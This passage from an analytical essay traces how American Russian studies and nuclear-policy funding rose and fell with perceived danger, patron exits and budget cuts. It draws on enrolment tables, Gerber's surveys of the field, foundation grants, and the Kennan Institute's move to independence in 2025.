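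By 30 September it was unclear whether any applicant would be paid. That day JNCL-NCLIS's *Newsroom*, the news page of a coalition of language organisations, reported that the awards "appear to have been paused". In October it reported that the military's education agency had given $15 million, through a different programme, to nine language-teaching projects covering Spanish, French, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and German. Russian may be missing only because of who applied, but its absence is another sign that a war in Europe does not automatically bring money for Russian classes.

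None of the three accounts of the field predicts the events of 2025 and 2026. The threat to the programmes came from an administration hostile to international education in general, and Congress defended them as a whole.

### Foundation money spent in Russia

After the Cold War, the MacArthur Foundation spent $179 million on Russia from 1991 to 2011, and the Ford Foundation spent $106 million from 2000 to 2009, according to Yalowitz and Rojansky. Ford's total is more than twice what Title VIII paid out over the same ten years. But these figures don't measure support for American scholars, so they don't show that the field was richer than ever.

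Much of the money went to Russians. Ford opened an office in Moscow in 1996 and by 2005 had spent more than $25 million on higher education and scholarship in the country, according to Ford Foundation's *Revitalizing Academic Institutions in Countries in Transition*. It supported two new graduate institutions, the European University at St Petersburg and the New Economic School in Moscow, and paid for journals and networks of sociologists. It ended the programme in 2005 because its priorities had shifted. Ford had begun this work at about the time it was giving less to at least one leading American centre, Columbia's Harriman Institute. MacArthur's total combines grants "in and on" Russia, so we cannot tell from it how much reached Americans.

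The Carnegie Corporation of New York made a similar shift. Its *Strengthening Scholarship and Research in the Former Soviet Union* (2008) describes how its grants moved from American expertise on the region to reducing the danger of nuclear war, and then to scholars inside the former Soviet states. From 1999 the corporation built up nine research centres at Russian universities and four in neighbouring countries. Some of the money went through American organisations, including the successor to the scholars' National Council, but that portion paid for Russian scholars to visit the United States.

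Carnegie still worried about Russia. When its president, Vartan Gregorian, explained the programme, he cited the country's "vast arsenal of nuclear weapons", its poverty, its ethnic conflicts and the flight of its educated people. During the Cold War, the danger had come from a strong and secretive state, and the obvious response was to train Americans to understand it. In the 1990s, the danger was that a weak state might fall apart, and rebuilding its universities looked like a better use of the money. American specialists could therefore lose a foundation's support even though it still considered their region dangerous.

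### Students and degrees

The Modern Language Association (MLA) has surveyed language classes at American colleges since 1958. *NYT figures* (Scherr 1996), a Dartmouth professor's message to the field's mailing list, collects the MLA's counts for Russian up to 1995, rounded to the nearest thousand. Comparing these counts with the MLA's totals for all modern languages shows how much of each rise and fall was peculiar to Russian.

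| Year | Students of Russian | All modern languages | Russian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 31,000 | 608,749 | 5.1% |
| 1968 | 41,000 | 1,073,097 | 3.8% |
| 1970 | 36,000 | 1,067,217 | 3.4% |
| 1974 | 33,000 | 897,077 | 3.7% |
| 1977 | 28,000 | 883,222 | 3.2% |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 877,691 | 2.7% |
| 1983 | 30,000 | 922,439 | 3.3% |
| 1986 | 34,000 | 960,588 | 3.5% |
| 1990 | 44,626 | 1,138,880 | 3.9% |
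| 1995 | 24,729 | 1,096,603 | 2.3% |
| 1998 | 23,791 | 1,151,283 | 2.1% |

Russian lost about 41 per cent of its students between 1968 and 1980, while modern languages as a whole lost 18 per cent. Engerman is therefore right that the field was in trouble long before 1991. But the causes he stresses do not explain why Russian lost more than twice the share of students that languages in general did. Marshall Goldman's suggestion that Americans had become less afraid of the Soviets fits these numbers well, since relations between the superpowers eased during the détente of the 1970s.

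The recovery also partly fits this pattern. Enrolment in Russian grew by about 42 per cent from 1980 to 1986, as the superpowers quarrelled again, while enrolment in modern languages grew by 9 per cent. But Russian grew by another 31 per cent from 1986 to 1990, when fear was fading under Gorbachev.

Russian enrolment fell faster after 1990 than in any earlier decline, dropping 45 per cent in five years. Over the same period German lost 28 per cent of its students and French 25 per cent, while Chinese gained 36 per cent and Arabic 28 per cent (Rifkin 1996, *corrections on data in previous posting*). If German and French show what a European language would have lost anyway, Russian lost an extra 17 to 20 percentage points. Some of that extra loss was the end of the Gorbachev boom, since Russian enrolment in 1995 was almost the same as in 1980.

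The collapse in Russian enrolments was over by 1995. Russian lost only 3.8 per cent of its students in the next three years, half as much as German. The association's latest count, for 2021, was 17,598 students, 13.1 per cent fewer than in 2016. Over the same period, enrolments fell by 16.6 per cent for all languages and 27.4 per cent for Arabic. SRAS, which organises study abroad in the region, has surveyed colleges every year since 2018. Its *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes, 2025* suggests that bad relations with Moscow may be keeping up interest in Russian.

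Renewed fear of Russia may have slowed the decline, but it has not reversed it. In the SRAS survey, the average programme had 46 first- and second-year students in 2016, 40 in 2021 and 34 in 2025. The 85 programmes that reported in both 2015 and 2025 shrank by 38 per cent on average. Average enrolment held steady in 2025, partly because some of the smallest programmes had closed or suspended teaching and no longer lowered the average. Twelve programmes reported in 2025 that they had closed for good. Interest in Ukrainian has grown since the invasion, but so few students study it that one college's rise from one student to fifteen noticeably affects the national growth rate.

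Degrees in Russian language and literature fell more steadily. American universities awarded 715 in 1971, 593 in 1991 and 340 in 2011, according to the government statistics that Yalowitz and Rojansky cite. The number fell by 17 per cent in the first twenty years and 43 per cent in the next twenty, and about a third of the total loss came before the Soviet Union dissolved. Comparing only these three years may mislead, because many of the 1971 graduates had started Russian near the peak of the late 1960s, and many of the 1991 graduates had started during the Gorbachev boom. If degrees followed enrolment, they probably fell well below 593 in the early 1980s and then recovered. The figures would then overstate the loss after 1991 and understate the loss before it.

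### The predictions and the record

Each account gets some of the dates right, and each does better on one kind of support than on the others.

| Account | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy disappeared | Students leave soon after 1991 | Russian lost 45 per cent of its students by 1995, partly because a boom ended |
| The enemy disappeared | Funders leave soon after 1991 | Ford gave Columbia less in the 1990s; the deep federal cuts on record came in 2011, 2013 and 2025 |
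| The enemy disappeared | Russia loses more than other regions | Russian lost more students than other major languages from 1990 to 1995, and Title VIII lost all its money in 2013; the Title VI cuts of 2011 and 2025 hit centres for every region |
| The enemy disappeared | Support recovers when Americans fear Russia again | Title VIII returned after Crimea at less than half its 2012 budget; enrolment went on falling |
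| The field was already declining | Money and students fall before 1991 | Enrolment fell by 41 per cent from 1968 to 1980 but reached a record in 1990; Congress added new money in 1983 |
| The field was already declining | Other regional fields decline in much the same way | Title VI centres for all regions shared the cuts of 2011; students left Russian faster than other languages in the 1970s |
| The field changed without collapsing | Centres survive and take up new subjects | About fifteen centres in the 1990s and thirteen in 2025; Title VIII favoured countries other than Russia |
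| The field changed without collapsing | Training continues on a similar scale | Degrees in Russian fell by 43 per cent from 1991 to 2011 |

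## What expertise was lost and whether it could be rebuilt

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American officials and journalists complained that the United States had too few people who understood Russia, but nobody had good figures to test this. The Carnegie Corporation of New York therefore paid ASEEES to assess the field. Theodore Gerber of the University of Wisconsin-Madison ran the study, which came out in July 2015.

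### The survey of 2015

Gerber sent a questionnaire to 44 universities that each had a federally funded centre for the region, a graduate programme in Slavic languages or a well-known exchange with Russia. Thirty-six replied, including all those with federal centres. He also surveyed scholars who had done research on Russia in the previous five years, and about 660 of them answered most of his questions. He then interviewed nine officials and analysts in Washington and visited four leading programmes, at Columbia, Harvard, Berkeley and Indiana.

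Gerber concluded that research and graduate training remained strong in many respects. The scholars published some 2,300 peer-reviewed articles and about 370 research monographs in about five years, though co-authors may have counted the same work twice. About two-thirds had travelled to Russia for work, and nearly three-quarters of the active researchers had won a grant. New PhDs had spent about as many years learning Russian as those who graduated in the 1980s.

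The social sciences, however, were in what Gerber called a crisis. The 36 universities had 50 political scientists working on Russia in tenure-line posts, which are permanent or can become permanent. Economics, sociology, anthropology and geography had 44 combined. The universities awarded about seven doctorates a year to political scientists who worked on Russia, but over five years they awarded only five to sociologists and four to economists. Gerber counted generously, including anyone who devoted at least a quarter of their research or dissertation to Russia.

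Social scientists were also taking fewer courses about the country. Those who finished their doctorates in the 1990s had taken 7.4 on average, while those who finished after 2010 had taken 3.9. The average for those who finished in the 1980s or earlier was 5.6, so part of the drop was a return to the earlier level.

Gerber's survey cannot show how much the field had shrunk since the Cold War, because its figures are not comparable with those in the report the association commissioned from Dorothy Atkinson in 1991. So his evidence of decline comes mostly from what people remembered. About four-fifths of the social scientists agreed that graduate students in their field had become less interested in Russia since the early 1990s.

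The histories of individual departments are stronger evidence of lost expertise. Three prominent Russia specialists left Berkeley's political science department, and the university replaced none of them. Harvard's Government department had employed several senior scholars of the Soviet Union and Russia for decades, but by 2015 it had only one. Other scholars ranked these two universities as the best in the country for Russian studies, so weaker programmes probably did no better.

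People in Washington disagreed about how serious the problem was. One senior official told Gerber that "nobody with any real ambition and chops" had specialised in Russia since the early 1990s. Some officials blamed complacency after the Cold War, and several people thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had turned young people towards the Middle East and South Asia. The people who ran think tanks and expert networks, however, saw fewer young specialists but no fall in quality, and several thought that high demand for Soviet expertise had left the older generation "spoiled".

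### Fifty posts and seven doctorates a year

A small profession needs few recruits, so seven doctorates a year may be enough. If political scientists take up tenure-line posts at 35 and retire at 68, each post falls vacant once every 33 years, and fifty posts produce about 1.5 vacancies a year. The same calculation gives similar results for history and for Slavic languages and literature.

| Discipline | Tenure-line posts | Vacancies a year | Doctorates a year | Doctorates per vacancy |
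|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and literature | 161 | 4.9 | 25 | 5.2 |
| History | 69 | 2.1 | 13 | 6.3 |
| Political science | 50 | 1.5 | 7 | 4.6 |

Even if retirements were bunched together and half of the fifty political scientists left within ten years, universities would need only 2.5 replacements a year. Some new PhDs go to smaller colleges, to government or abroad, but if half of the seven each year did so, enough would remain to fill the vacancies. The shortage was therefore in hiring, and the number of doctorates would have become a problem only if universities had wanted many more specialists. To double the fifty posts in ten years, they would have needed to hire about six or seven people a year, nearly everyone who qualified.

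One of Gerber's findings seems to contradict the claim that departments were not hiring Russia specialists. Of the social scientists in his sample who had received their doctorates in the 2000s, 80 per cent held tenure-line posts, compared with 79 per cent of historians and 62 per cent of Slavists. Gerber warned that his sample made the job market look better than it was, because he recruited mainly through ASEEES and people who had left research were unlikely to be members.

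The social scientists who did find posts had also shifted their research away from Russia. Gerber asked them what share of their research concerned the country, in bands of twenty percentage points. The share had fallen most, by about one band, among those who earned their doctorates in the 2000s and had written substantially about Russia in their dissertations. A university can therefore lose expertise on Russia even if its faculty stay.

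Small numbers also make teaching difficult. Seven doctorates a year across 36 universities is an average of one Russia specialist per department about every five years, too few to fill a graduate course. Students taking two-year master's degrees on the region filled many of the places, but Berkeley had no large programme of this kind. As its professors left, fewer doctoral students came to study Russian politics, which gave the departments less reason to hire.

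### Why centres could not hire

Staff at Berkeley's institute for the region worried about the gaps but could do little, because American universities leave most hiring to departments. A political science department advertises a post, chooses among the candidates and later judges whether the new professor deserves tenure. A regional centre brings together professors whom the departments have already chosen. It can pay for visitors, conferences and students' travel, and it can lobby for an appointment, but it seldom has posts of its own, and a grant that lasts a few years cannot fund a permanent one.

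Departments also have different priorities, and in political science the dispute over formal theory had made it harder to defend hiring a specialist on one country. Gerber found that the leading programmes had become strong because their departments happened to hire several people who worked on Russia. The centres could not make those departments hire such specialists again.

The change in political science cannot fully explain the decline, because departments at Harvard and elsewhere still set aside posts for China specialists. Senior professors at Harvard's Davis Center told Gerber that young Americans saw Russia as neither a serious threat nor a promising economy, while interest in China and the Middle East had grown. This supports the view that the field declined because the Soviet threat disappeared, though China's economy, as well as its power, attracted students.

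In 2012 Indiana University created a school of global and international studies that could hire its own professors, and the Russian centre hoped for a share of the posts. Gerber thought this was promising but expected disputes with the older departments, which might lose students to the new courses. His main proposal was that donors should pay for the first years of new posts. Centres would compete for the money, and departments at each university for the post.

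### What an endowment protects

Columbia and Harvard were better placed than most universities because their institutes had large endowments, from W. Averell Harriman and the Davis family. These gave them income to spend every year, regardless of outside concern about Russia. Columbia's institute lost its Title VI centre grant in one competition and its FLAS fellowships in the next, yet it still had a large staff, a full programme of events and money for students. Berkeley, with a modest endowment, suffered from cuts in state, university and federal funds.

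Wealth did less to protect teaching posts. Harvard's Davis Center was among the richest in the field, but the university's Government department still shrank to one Russia specialist, who held an endowed chair, a post whose salary comes from its own invested fund. Columbia remained very strong in political science, but it had gone for years without enough historians of Russia, and its economists who worked on the country had left or retired. An institute's endowment keeps the institute open, but a professorship is protected only if it has an endowment of its own. In 2015 the Davis Center was hoping to raise money for an endowed professorship in the social sciences.

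### From first language class to secure post

When posts disappear, the lost expertise is slow to replace because training an expert takes roughly 17 to 20 years. A student who starts Russian in the first year of university needs four years to graduate. Gerber's respondents who finished after 2010 then took a little over seven years to earn a doctorate, in all three of the main fields. Many new PhDs spend up to three years in temporary posts, and American universities usually decide on tenure after about six years more. A separate master's degree can add another two years. Stephen Hanson similarly remarked that deep understanding of the region takes twenty years.

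An eighteen-year-old who took up Russian in the autumn of 2014 because of Russia's annexation of Crimea would have finished a doctorate in about 2025 and could expect tenure in the early 2030s. One who started after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could expect it in about 2040. Neither group could have refilled the senior ranks by now, however much the government spent.

Recruiting people who already know the language or the subject is quicker than training beginners. Students who grew up speaking Russian can skip the language classes, and Gerber's interviewees in Washington called students from the region a vital source of new people. Scholars who have moved to other subjects can also return. But both groups need jobs, and universities need professors who already know the country to train beginners. A department that leaves its Russia post empty for a generation has to hire its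 next specialist from elsewhere.

### After Crimea

In 2014 Angela Stent, a Russia specialist at Georgetown University, wrote that a doctoral student seeking an academic job would have to be "very brave or dedicated" to choose Russia. Park reported that Michael McFaul, just back from the embassy in Moscow, warned around the same time that universities were no longer supplying the government with people interested in Russia.

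The largest gift that followed directly from the 2015 survey came from Carnegie, which in 2016 gave $1 million each to Columbia, Indiana and Wisconsin-Madison, to spend over two years. Vartan Gregorian, Carnegie's president, said the field had "atrophied over years of neglect and underfunding". Eurasianet, a news site that Columbia's Harriman Institute then hosted, reported that the universities planned to spend the money on faculty hires, courses, graduate students and exchanges. Cooley wanted steadier support from the government, which he said should not "lurch from crisis to crisis".

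A grant of this size could do little to fund permanent posts. Columbia's $1 million, spread over a 33-year career, would have come to about $30,000 a year, far less than a professor's salary. A university that used the grant to hire a professor would have had to pay nearly all of the salary itself.

At Columbia, most of the money seems to have gone on work that could start immediately. The Harriman Institute ran a monthly seminar with New York University for scholars and policymakers, and gave research and travel grants to graduate students around the country. Timothy Frye, who ran the student grants, called them "a lifeline" for students at state universities with little money for travel. In *A Decade-long Program at Harriman Expands Research and Interest in Russian Studies*, Udensiva-Brenner mentions no new professorship, but she also credits the programme with a 2018 workshop on governments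 that pursue their critics abroad. She says this work helped persuade the State Department to cover the subject in its human rights report for 2022, though she was writing in the institute's own magazine.

The pandemic stopped research trips to Russia in 2020, and the invasion of Ukraine officially ended them. Students used their grants in the Baltic states or Bulgaria instead. The programme closed with a conference in September 2025. One panel, on Russia's political economy, had four scholars, from Richmond, Yale, Kansas and Vanderbilt, according to the Harriman Institute's *Harriman Carnegie Corporation Russian Studies Capstone Conference* (2025). One of them, Egor Lazarev, had finished his doctorate at Columbia in 2018 and published a book on Chechnya that grew out of the programme's conferences. Some universities evidently still employed young specialists on Russia.

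Teaching posts continued to disappear elsewhere. To reduce a deficit, Ohio University dismissed more than fifty teachers on temporary contracts in 2020, including its only two instructors of Russian. Kokobobo and Lucey, two specialists in Russian studies, pointed out that Russian depends on temporary teachers more than more common languages do, which makes it easy to cut. More than 700 scholars signed a letter of protest citing the government's classification of Russian as a critical language. Public Seminar reported that by 2024 the university offered no courses on Russia for the first time in 75 years.

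Gerber repeated his study in 2022, after eight years of worsening relations with Russia, and found that nearly all measures of the field's size had declined. Compared with 2009 to 2014, fewer students interested in Russia were starting doctorates, professors were supervising fewer dissertations, and departments had fewer faculty with expertise on the country. Scholars also published less in nine of eleven categories and briefed policymakers less often. They still rated the quality of the research highly. The comparison is rough because far fewer people answered than in 2015, only about 300 for many questions.

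A tenured political scientist told the researchers that there were "no jobs for Russianists" in the discipline and had not been for a very long time. One historian said that professors had spent two decades discouraging talented students from entering the field because there were no academic posts, although government agencies and other organisations in Washington wanted experts. ASEEES reports that the share of researchers with doctorates who held tenure-line posts had remained steady. The field could still have been shrinking, because the survey probably again missed most people who had left research.

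Renewed danger had increased the government's demand for experts, but history and political science departments do not hire to meet the government's needs. Several think-tank analysts said that China had drawn ambitious young people in Washington away from Russia in the 2010s, as terrorism had done before. By one estimate, the city would lose 80 per cent of its Russia experts when the older generation retired.

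### After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine

The invasion of February 2022 made Russia more dangerous and much harder to study. American scholars lost access to archives and reliable data, and they could no longer interview officials without putting people at risk. Cooley said sanctions prevented his institute from paying Russian nationals. Exchange programmes closed, so American students of Russian went to Georgia, Armenia and the Baltic states. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Russian Studies Is Grappling with the War in Ukraine*, 44 per cent of the scholars in the 2022 survey had abandoned or suspended research projects, partly because of the war. About 65 per cent expected the war to reduce the number of new doctoral students working on Russia.

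The founders of Soviet studies also worked on a closed country, using newspapers and interviews with refugees. Their successors can similarly study émigrés and social media, or use KGB files in Kyiv and Riga. Some are considering hiring firms with contacts in Russia to do fieldwork, though this could endanger the firms' Russian employees. George Washington University set up a centre, The Russia Program, to develop methods like these, and it published *Russia studies ecosystem*.

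Losing access may nevertheless do more harm now than in 1948. Libman (2023) argues in *Russian Studies on the Eve of a New Start* that the field won recognition in the social sciences after 1991 partly through extensive field research, and that isolation and war endanger this recognition. Kluckhohn's team at Harvard had no competitors who could run a survey in Moscow, whereas a young political scientist who studies Russia today competes for posts with Latin America specialists who can still do fieldwork in their region.

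The war also led scholars of Russia to do more research on its neighbours. About a third of those in the 2022 survey said it had led them to start new research on Ukraine, and 36 per cent had started work on other countries in the region. A third had started new projects on Russia itself. Since everyone in the sample already worked on Russia, much of the new expertise on its neighbours came from existing specialists changing subject. Retraining them is faster than training beginners, but it does not increase the number of specialists.

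Many scholars wanted the shift for its own sake. They thought the field had looked at the whole region from Moscow's point of view, and they called for it to "decolonise" by giving more attention to non-Russian peoples, both inside and outside Russia. In the 2022 survey, 60 per cent supported this aim at least somewhat and 15 per cent opposed it. Respondents were more divided over whether to take resources from research on Russia. Some 54 per cent would support extra resources for research on other countries only if research on Russia lost none, and 40 per cent would support them even if it did.

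Funding may also have encouraged the change. Two American academics told Public Seminar that scholars often chose such topics because they were looking for money. Daniel Kotsyubinsky, a historian in Russia who had taught American exchange students, objected that a country with such a large nuclear arsenal remained dangerous and that neglecting it would be "self-deception".

The field showed a few signs of recovery. Some Washington think tanks hired Russia specialists after the invasion, and one professor's course on contemporary Russia filled up in the autumn of 2022. Several scholars had noticed more permanent posts in Russian history during the previous two years. They attributed the increase to retirements and to searches that universities had postponed during the pandemic, and did not know whether it would last.

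### The Kennan Institute after 2024

The Kennan Institute, which had passed some Title VIII money on to scholars, nearly disappeared in the fourth year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. It was the oldest and largest programme of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank chartered by Congress. In March 2025 President Trump signed an order to close several government bodies, including the Wilson Center (Kramer 2025, *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*).

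A few weeks later Elon Musk's cost-cutting task force put about 130 of the centre's employees on leave and blocked their work email. Only five people would remain, the number the centre's charter required, according to The New York Times' *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025). The institute suspended that year's competition for its Billington Fellowship. The order made no exception for work on Russia, and neither did the cancellation of the Title VI grants later that year.

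The institute survived by leaving the government. It reopened in November 2025 as an independent charity, with the historian Michael Kimmage still its director. Its launch posts said it would cover Russia, Ukraine, Central Asia, the South Caucasus and the wider region (Kennan Institute, 2025). By the autumn of 2026 it was publishing articles, holding events and asking the public for donations, with three membership levels from $250 to $5,000 (Kennan Institute, *Donate*).

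In March 2026 Carnegie gave the institute a further $500,000 and, at the same meeting, gave $1 million to a separate research centre on Russia and Eurasia at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). Carnegie was still interested in the region, but *Kennan Institute* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) describes the institute's money as "a final grant for core support", which pays for staff and running costs. The grant lasts 18 months, so the institute has until about September 2027 to find other donors.

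## What the case shows about fields funded because of one danger

A field funded because of one danger can decline for three different reasons. The danger can end. People can lose interest in a danger that is still there, because they have grown used to it or because a newer one has appeared. A funder can also leave for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a new president or a budget crisis. Concluding from Soviet studies that such a field will fall with its danger treats these three events as one.

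How to respond to a funding cut depends on why it happened. If the danger has ended, the country may need fewer specialists, and some of the cut may be sensible. If the danger remains but attention has moved elsewhere, the need is as great as before, and the money may return after the next crisis, though perhaps too late to keep the specialists. If a funder has left, the field's prospects depend on how many other funders it has.

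### How the losses in Russian studies compare

Russian studies suffered all three, and several of its losses had more than one cause.

| Loss | Closest match | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Ford turns to other causes, from about 1967 | A patron left | Americans were also becoming less afraid of the Soviets |
| Russian loses students, 1968 to 1980 | Attention moved | Other languages lost students too |
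| Russian loses students, 1990 to 1995 | The danger ended | The Gorbachev boom ended at the same time |
| Research institutes in Switzerland and Munich close, 1994 | The danger ended | Russia kept its nuclear weapons |
| Congress cuts Title VI, 2011 | A patron left | None specific to Russia; every region lost money |
| Title VIII gets nothing, 2013 | Attention moved | The State Department was short of money |
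| The Education Department cancels Title VI grants, 2025 | A patron left | Congress voted new money within months |

Only the losses of the early 1990s fit the simple story that a field declines when the danger it was funded to study passes. Even then the danger had only shrunk, because a poorer and less stable country now held the weapons that had made the Soviet Union frightening.

The categories overlap because foundation boards and members of Congress follow the news. A rough test is whether the patron's reason would still have applied if the danger had been growing. Ford's view that a twenty-seven-year-old centre should support itself would have, and so would the reason for the 2025 notice, which went to centres for every region.

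### MacArthur's exit from nuclear weapons policy

Nuclear weapons policy is a useful comparison because the weapons remained after the Cold War. The field consists of think tanks, university centres and campaign groups that try to prevent nuclear war, and it depends on a handful of foundations. One of the largest was the MacArthur Foundation. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million from 2015 to 2020. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave the field about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million, roughly a third, came from MacArthur. The foundation estimated its own share at around 45 per cent.

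Other foundations had been leaving for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur vice president's figures for international security, a broader category. In 1984, 75 foundations made grants in it, falling to 55 by 1988 and 25 by 1994. The number fell by about five a year both before and after 1988, so these counts show no sudden break when the Soviet Union dissolved. They do not measure how much money each foundation gave.

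In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a fixed end. It wanted to stop countries producing the uranium and plutonium that weapons need, and to eliminate existing stocks. Its targets were a stronger system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues assessed the programme for the foundation in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), after 228 grants had gone to 88 organisations. They found that grantees had kept diplomats talking and given officials credible proposals. But much of the progress was "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it, and they found no evidence that the treaty system was becoming stable enough for the larger goals.

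MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, and spent a further $30 million over three years to lessen the effect of its departure. It explained that it saw no "line-of-sight" to its targets, either through its grants or through events in the world. Its president, John Palfrey, later told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that a foundation could not "change with the times" if it never ended programmes.

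Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the MacArthur Foundation's programme, wrote in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that nuclear risk would outlast it, and nobody at the foundation argued that the danger had passed. By the time they wrote, Russia had invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons, so MacArthur is a clear case of a funder leaving while the danger grew.

The missed targets explain why MacArthur abandoned its strategy but not why it left the subject altogether. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end production of weapons material since the 1960s, so five or ten years was an unrealistic deadline. The foundation could have chosen more modest goals. One reason it didn't may be that few people were left inside to argue for them. Palfrey had become president only in 2019, and Emma Belcher,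 who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. Title VIII had also lost its main defenders shortly before the State Department stopped paying for it.

### What the nuclear field lost and who stepped in

The damage varied between organisations. John Tierney, a former congressman who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters that his group was losing its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year, but by 2024 he was describing its operations as "very stable". Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the withdrawal disruptive. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten core organisations the foundation had tried to preserve found some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping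 up their work.

Some grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was scarce and working conditions were poor. The foundation had spent $5.5 million of its exit money on bringing in new people. As with Title VIII, those who had joined the field most recently had the least protection.

Toma expected the gap to be only about $5 million a year once the exit grants ended, because Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, planned to give about $10 million a year. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, that money was to come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 in a financial scandal unrelated to nuclear weapons, and Longview had only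 about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023. On Toma's figures, the gap would then have been closer to $15 million than to $5 million. Another large donor, Open Philanthropy, chose to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity.

In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview and other donors partly replaced MacArthur's funding by forming a consortium to spend $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur had given each year, and not all of it was new money, since Carnegie was already one of the field's largest funders.

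The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and in January 2026 it gave $5.44 million to twelve of them, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the promising proposals had asked for more than $68 million, so the awards covered about 8 per cent of that amount. The grants paid for particular projects, such as a study of how to verify a ban on nuclear weapons in space, whereas MacArthur's core grantees had valued its money because they could spend it on salaries and rent. A second call followed in the spring of 2026, after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired.

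### The study of political Islam after 2001

In *Jihadology*, Engerman, a historian of Soviet studies, compares that field with American efforts to understand militant Islam. In his view, both enemies posed ideological as well as military threats, and both times the government was caught with few people who knew the languages. He thought the government had ignored the most useful lesson of the 1940s, to build a field before asking it for answers. For example, he wanted a counterpart to the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press* because someone had to sift and translate a vast and obscure body of writing before most scholars could use it.

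The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought new money for language study. *Sino Is the New Soviet*, an article in the SAIS Observer, a student newspaper at Johns Hopkins University, describes how the US government expanded training in languages it considered critical to security and launched a National Security Language Initiative in 2006. Chinese was one of those languages, so the response to terrorism also helped fund the study of China, which had nothing to do with the attacks.

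In December 2008 the Pentagon added the Minerva Initiative, which offered grants to social scientists. Engerman objected that the grants went to a small group of established scholars, most of whom had already worked with the government, and covered only five topics, ranging from the archives of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party to the Chinese military. He told Inside Higher Ed that Pentagon officials chose the subjects and many of the judges, whereas the National Council of 1978 had left those choices to scholars. He was harsher about the Human Terrain System, under which the Army sent social scientists to work alongside front-line troops. Three of the social scientists had been killed, and he thought the scheme ignored how scholarship works. Neither programme invested in fellowships or language training, which had made Sovietology more than a service for the security agencies.

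The later decline is harder to measure because the money was spread across many departments instead of funding a single field. The available evidence suggests that attention moved elsewhere. Carnegie dropped its fellowships on Muslim societies, ambitious young people in Washington turned to China, and after 2016 Arabic enrollment fell faster than language enrollment overall. Arabic enrollment is only a rough guide to interest in political Islam, though, because students learn the language for many reasons.

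Minerva's list of topics suggests another difference from Soviet studies. A programme that funds research on the Pentagon's current concerns can move from Iraq to China by changing its list. A university that has hired a professor of Arabic can't switch subjects that way, but it will still have someone who reads Arabic when attention returns to Iraq.

### The case for relying on danger

A field that addresses a danger can attract funding quickly. Congress funded the study of the Soviet Union's languages within a year of Sputnik, while decades of admiration for Russian literature had produced only a handful of American specialists. Probably no other argument would have persuaded legislators to pay for Uzbek instruction.

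Reasons other than danger could also justify starting an institute. Geroid Robinson planned Columbia's while the Soviet Union was an ally. But fear of the Soviet Union later led to much larger funding. The Air Force spent more than three times Columbia's founding grant on a single Harvard project.

Money raised in this way also paid for work that had little to do with the threat. The SAIS Observer quotes Engerman's finding that by the 1960s the Ford Foundation and the State Department were each spending more than $300,000 a year on scholarly exchanges with the Soviet Union. Both knew that as many as three-quarters of the participants were historians and other humanists. Engerman told ChinaTalk that enrollment in Spanish, like enrollment in Russian, doubled within four years after 1958.

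Expertise funded because of one danger can prove useful when the danger changes. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon recalled that no plan existed for securing loose Soviet nuclear weapons until experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Foundations had supported their community through the Cold War. Krepon was appealing for more such funding, but his example is strong because nobody could have trained those experts in the months when the Soviet Union was falling apart.

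### The case against it

A field funded because of one danger tends to study what its sponsors fear. Scholars neglected the non-Russian nationalities partly because of a general belief that, as Engerman puts it, "only Moscow mattered". Sponsors can also change their minds about what research is useful without becoming less afraid, as the Air Force did when it lost interest in Soviet society.

More seriously, funding a field because of a danger gives funders two opposite reasons to stop. They can leave because the danger has gone, or because years of grants have not reduced it. Arms control groups faced both. Persbo and Seyle recount that some funders thought the work had stalled. When the Cold War ended well, many analysts doubted that private money had contributed much. MacArthur then left because progress was too slow. When a field promises to reduce a danger, funders have reason to measure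 whether it has. Soviet studies largely escaped that test because its funders had paid it to understand the Soviet Union and never expected professors to make the country less dangerous.

Persbo and Seyle compare nuclear funding to the "panic-neglect" cycle in preparing for pandemics, in which people overrate a threat while it is vivid and then forget about it. They work for PAX sapiens, a member of the new consortium, so they have an interest in steadier funding. But the cycle fits Title VIII, which resumed only after Russia annexed Crimea.

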